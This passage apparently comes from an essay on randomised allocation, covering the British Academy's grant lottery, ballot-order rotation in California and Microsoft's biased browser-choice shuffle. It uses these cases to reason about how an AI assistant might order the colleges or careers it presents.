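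In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, a conference paper on who applies, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two Academy fellowships, because other things might have raised the number of applicants. They found that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. The number rose at both Russell Group universities (which are large and research-intensive) and other universities, and especially among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the Academy.

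The table shows how the shares changed. The last row comes from Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) and covers the first four rounds.

| Group | Applications before | Applications after | Awards before | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
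| All non-white applicants | 25% | 35% | 19% | 34% |

In the first two rows, awards rose because applications did. The gap between a group's share of applications and its share of awards stayed at two percentage points for Asian researchers and one for Black researchers. An even draw gives everyone in the pool the same chance, so any remaining gap must come from the assessors' threshold or from luck. In the last row, the gap shrank from six points to one. Either it closed mainly among groups other than these two, or the two sets of figures cover different rounds.

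Hetan Shah, the Academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that he had not expected the announcement alone to attract people who had previously ruled themselves out. This change is more welcome than the one Elster feared, but Elster worried about the quality of applicants, and these figures describe their backgrounds and universities. The steady pass rate is slightly reassuring about quality, though assessors may have adjusted their standards to the applications they received. The Academy also hopes that applicants will stop checking and editing their proposals "time and time again". That would save effort, but the lottery also means that nobody gains from making a fundable proposal excellent. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it needs more time to see what research the grants produce.

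#### What the losers hear

The Academy tells people who lose the draw that their applications were fundable but that it ran out of money. Shah said that early-career researchers seemed to prefer this because they could tell their universities that they had passed the quality test. He called the evidence anecdotal, and it comes from the head of the organisation running the lottery. Still, it suggests that a draw can be kinder to losers when a separate judgement of quality comes first.

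A losing applicant may resubmit the same proposal once, but has to wait a full round and pass the threshold again. From 2026 the SNSF also limits each researcher to one project proposal in twelve months, though fundsforNGOs (2026) reports limited exceptions for proposals affected by random selection. These exceptions are more consistent than the limit itself with telling losing applicants that nothing was wrong with their work.

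#### Whether the draw removes bias

The Natural Environment Research Council, part of the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), funds the best proposals, draws lots among the next best and rejects the rest. UKRI (2025) compared 606 applications and 112 awards under this scheme with the schemes it replaced. Differences in award rates by age, disability, ethnicity and sex were typically about half as large as before.

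The lottery may not have caused these reductions, because the council had changed many other things at the same time and the reductions were small enough to be due to chance. Some draws also happened to reduce the differences almost as much as any draw could have. UKRI concludes that even a draw among all fundable proposals could not have removed the differences, because panels more often rated proposals from under-represented groups as uncompetitive, which kept them out of the draw.

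### Candidates on the ballot

California used to list incumbents first on its ballots. Since 1975, according to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, officials have drawn the letters of the alphabet at random and sorted everyone who qualifies for the ballot by that new alphabet. If W comes out before B, Wilson goes above Brown. For statewide offices, they then rotate the list so that the candidate at the top in one Assembly district moves to the bottom in the next.

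Because chance sets the order of names on the ballot, researchers can measure the effect of being listed first. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied California's statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. They found little effect on major-party candidates in general elections, where most voters can rely on the party label. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, being listed first increased a candidate's vote share by about two percentage points.

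Suppose three candidates would otherwise tie, and being listed first on the ballot gives a candidate two extra points. If the order is fixed, the same candidate always gets them. A single draw gives each candidate one chance in three of getting them, but somebody still wins because of the draw. If the order rotates across districts, each candidate gets them in about a third of the districts, so the statewide totals are nearly even, even though voters are just as likely to favour the first name they see.

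A town council election may take place within a single district, so the order of candidates can't be rotated across districts. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) examines over 29,000 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021, and reports that candidates listed first receive more votes even when the order is random. The random order gave each candidate the same chance of being listed first, but it still influenced the result.

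*Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* finds that some voters rank candidates in a pattern, for instance straight down the page. Randomising the order of names on the ballot stops these patterns from consistently helping one candidate, but they can still affect who wins.

An AI assistant could rotate the order in which it lists colleges, as California rotates the order of candidates on its ballots, so that each gets a turn at the top. Candidates for office, however, have a clearer claim, in Broome's sense, to equal treatment than colleges do.

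### Browser choice screens

In 2010 Microsoft had to offer Windows users in the European Union a choice of browsers, after regulators objected to its bundling Internet Explorer with Windows. The screen was supposed to show the five browsers with the largest market share first, followed by seven less popular ones, with each group in random order, so only the leading five could appear in the best places.

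#### The faulty shuffle

The order of the browsers on Microsoft's ballot was not very random. In a fair shuffle, each of the five browsers would come first 20% of the time. A test quoted in Techrights' *Microsoft Claimed to be Cheating in Web Browsers Ballot* (2010) found Chrome first in more than a quarter of page loads and Internet Explorer first in only 13.8%. The software engineer Rob Weir then ran Microsoft's code 10,000 times, and IT World Canada reports that Internet Explorer came fifth in half of the runs.

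The programmer had used a sorting function to shuffle the list. Such a function repeatedly compares two items to decide which should come first, and Microsoft's code made the result of each comparison random. *Shuffling tricks* (2010), a blog post about the error, attributes it to a wrong assumption about how the function works. A simple sorting method shows why random results are not enough.

Suppose a program starts with music, nursing and farming in that order. It tosses a coin to decide whether nursing moves ahead of music. It then tosses again to decide whether farming moves ahead of whichever career is now second.

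- Half the time farming loses this toss and stays last.
- If farming wins, it is compared with the first career, and another toss decides whether it moves to the top. It therefore comes second a quarter of the time and first a quarter of the time.

A fair shuffle would put farming in each of the three places a third of the time. Although every toss was fair, farming had to win two in a row to come first, while one loss was enough to keep it last.

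Weir recommended the Fisher–Yates shuffle. It draws one of the five browsers for first place, then one of the remaining four for second, and so on, which makes all 120 orders equally likely. Microsoft told IT Pro that it had changed the code (*Microsoft tweaks browser ballot*). If first place was the best, the error had hurt Microsoft's own browser, so it was probably an honest mistake.

Outsiders noticed because they could load the page repeatedly, whereas someone installing a browser at home saw it only once.

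#### Screens under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large technology platforms, requires browser choice screens on phones. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) tested possible designs before the requirement took effect. The study had 12,000 participants in Germany, Spain and Poland, according to TechSpot's *Mozilla warns of potential dark patterns in new browser choice screens coming to Europe*. The order of the browsers strongly affected which one people chose. Showing more information and more browsers also changed people's choices and made them more satisfied.

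*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, from 15 months after the law began to apply, people used Firefox 113% more on iPhones and iPads, and 12% more on Android, than they would have without the law. Android mostly showed the choice screen on new devices, while Apple also showed it on existing ones. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

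These figures measure the effect of having a choice screen and don't separate the effect of random order from that of asking people to choose. The gap between the two systems suggests that the number of people asked matters a great deal. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* counts the people who picked Firefox, some of whom would presumably have installed it anyway. Vasquez Duque (2025) says in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* that there is limited evidence that choice screens work. The European Commission investigated Apple's screen, and Euronews (2026) reports that it closed the case after Apple agreed to make the screen easier to use.

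### From choice screens to AI advice

Google's screen for choosing a search engine on new Android devices comes closer to an assistant's list of options. According to Digital Thrive's *The Regulatory Foundation*, the screen lists up to 12 eligible search services "in random order each time the screen appears to prevent positional bias". People chose DuckDuckGo more often than Bing, but Google's market share hardly changed. Anyone who already wants Google can find it anywhere in the list, much as voters in a general election can find their party.

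This is a random order within a menu, with no recommendation. An AI company that randomised careers or colleges would have more to explain, because its assistant also selects and describes the options. The company could publish how options enter the pool, when the assistant ranks them instead of shuffling them, and how often it draws again. Microsoft's mistake is a good reason to publish the observed frequencies too. The assistant could also follow the British Academy's example and tell the school-leaver that all three colleges met the same standard and that chance decided only their order.

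Most of these practices exist to treat rivals fairly, such as researchers competing for the same money, candidates for the same office or browser makers for the same users. A person installing a browser is choosing for herself, as the school-leaver is, but the random order is meant to protect competition between companies, and she can easily change her browser later.

The British Academy's pool probably comes closest to containing incomparable options. A study of shipwrecks and a study of accounting can both pass the threshold, and nobody has to say which is more valuable. But with enough money, the British Academy would fund every application that passes and would not need a lottery, whereas the school-leaver would still have to choose between music, nursing and the farm.
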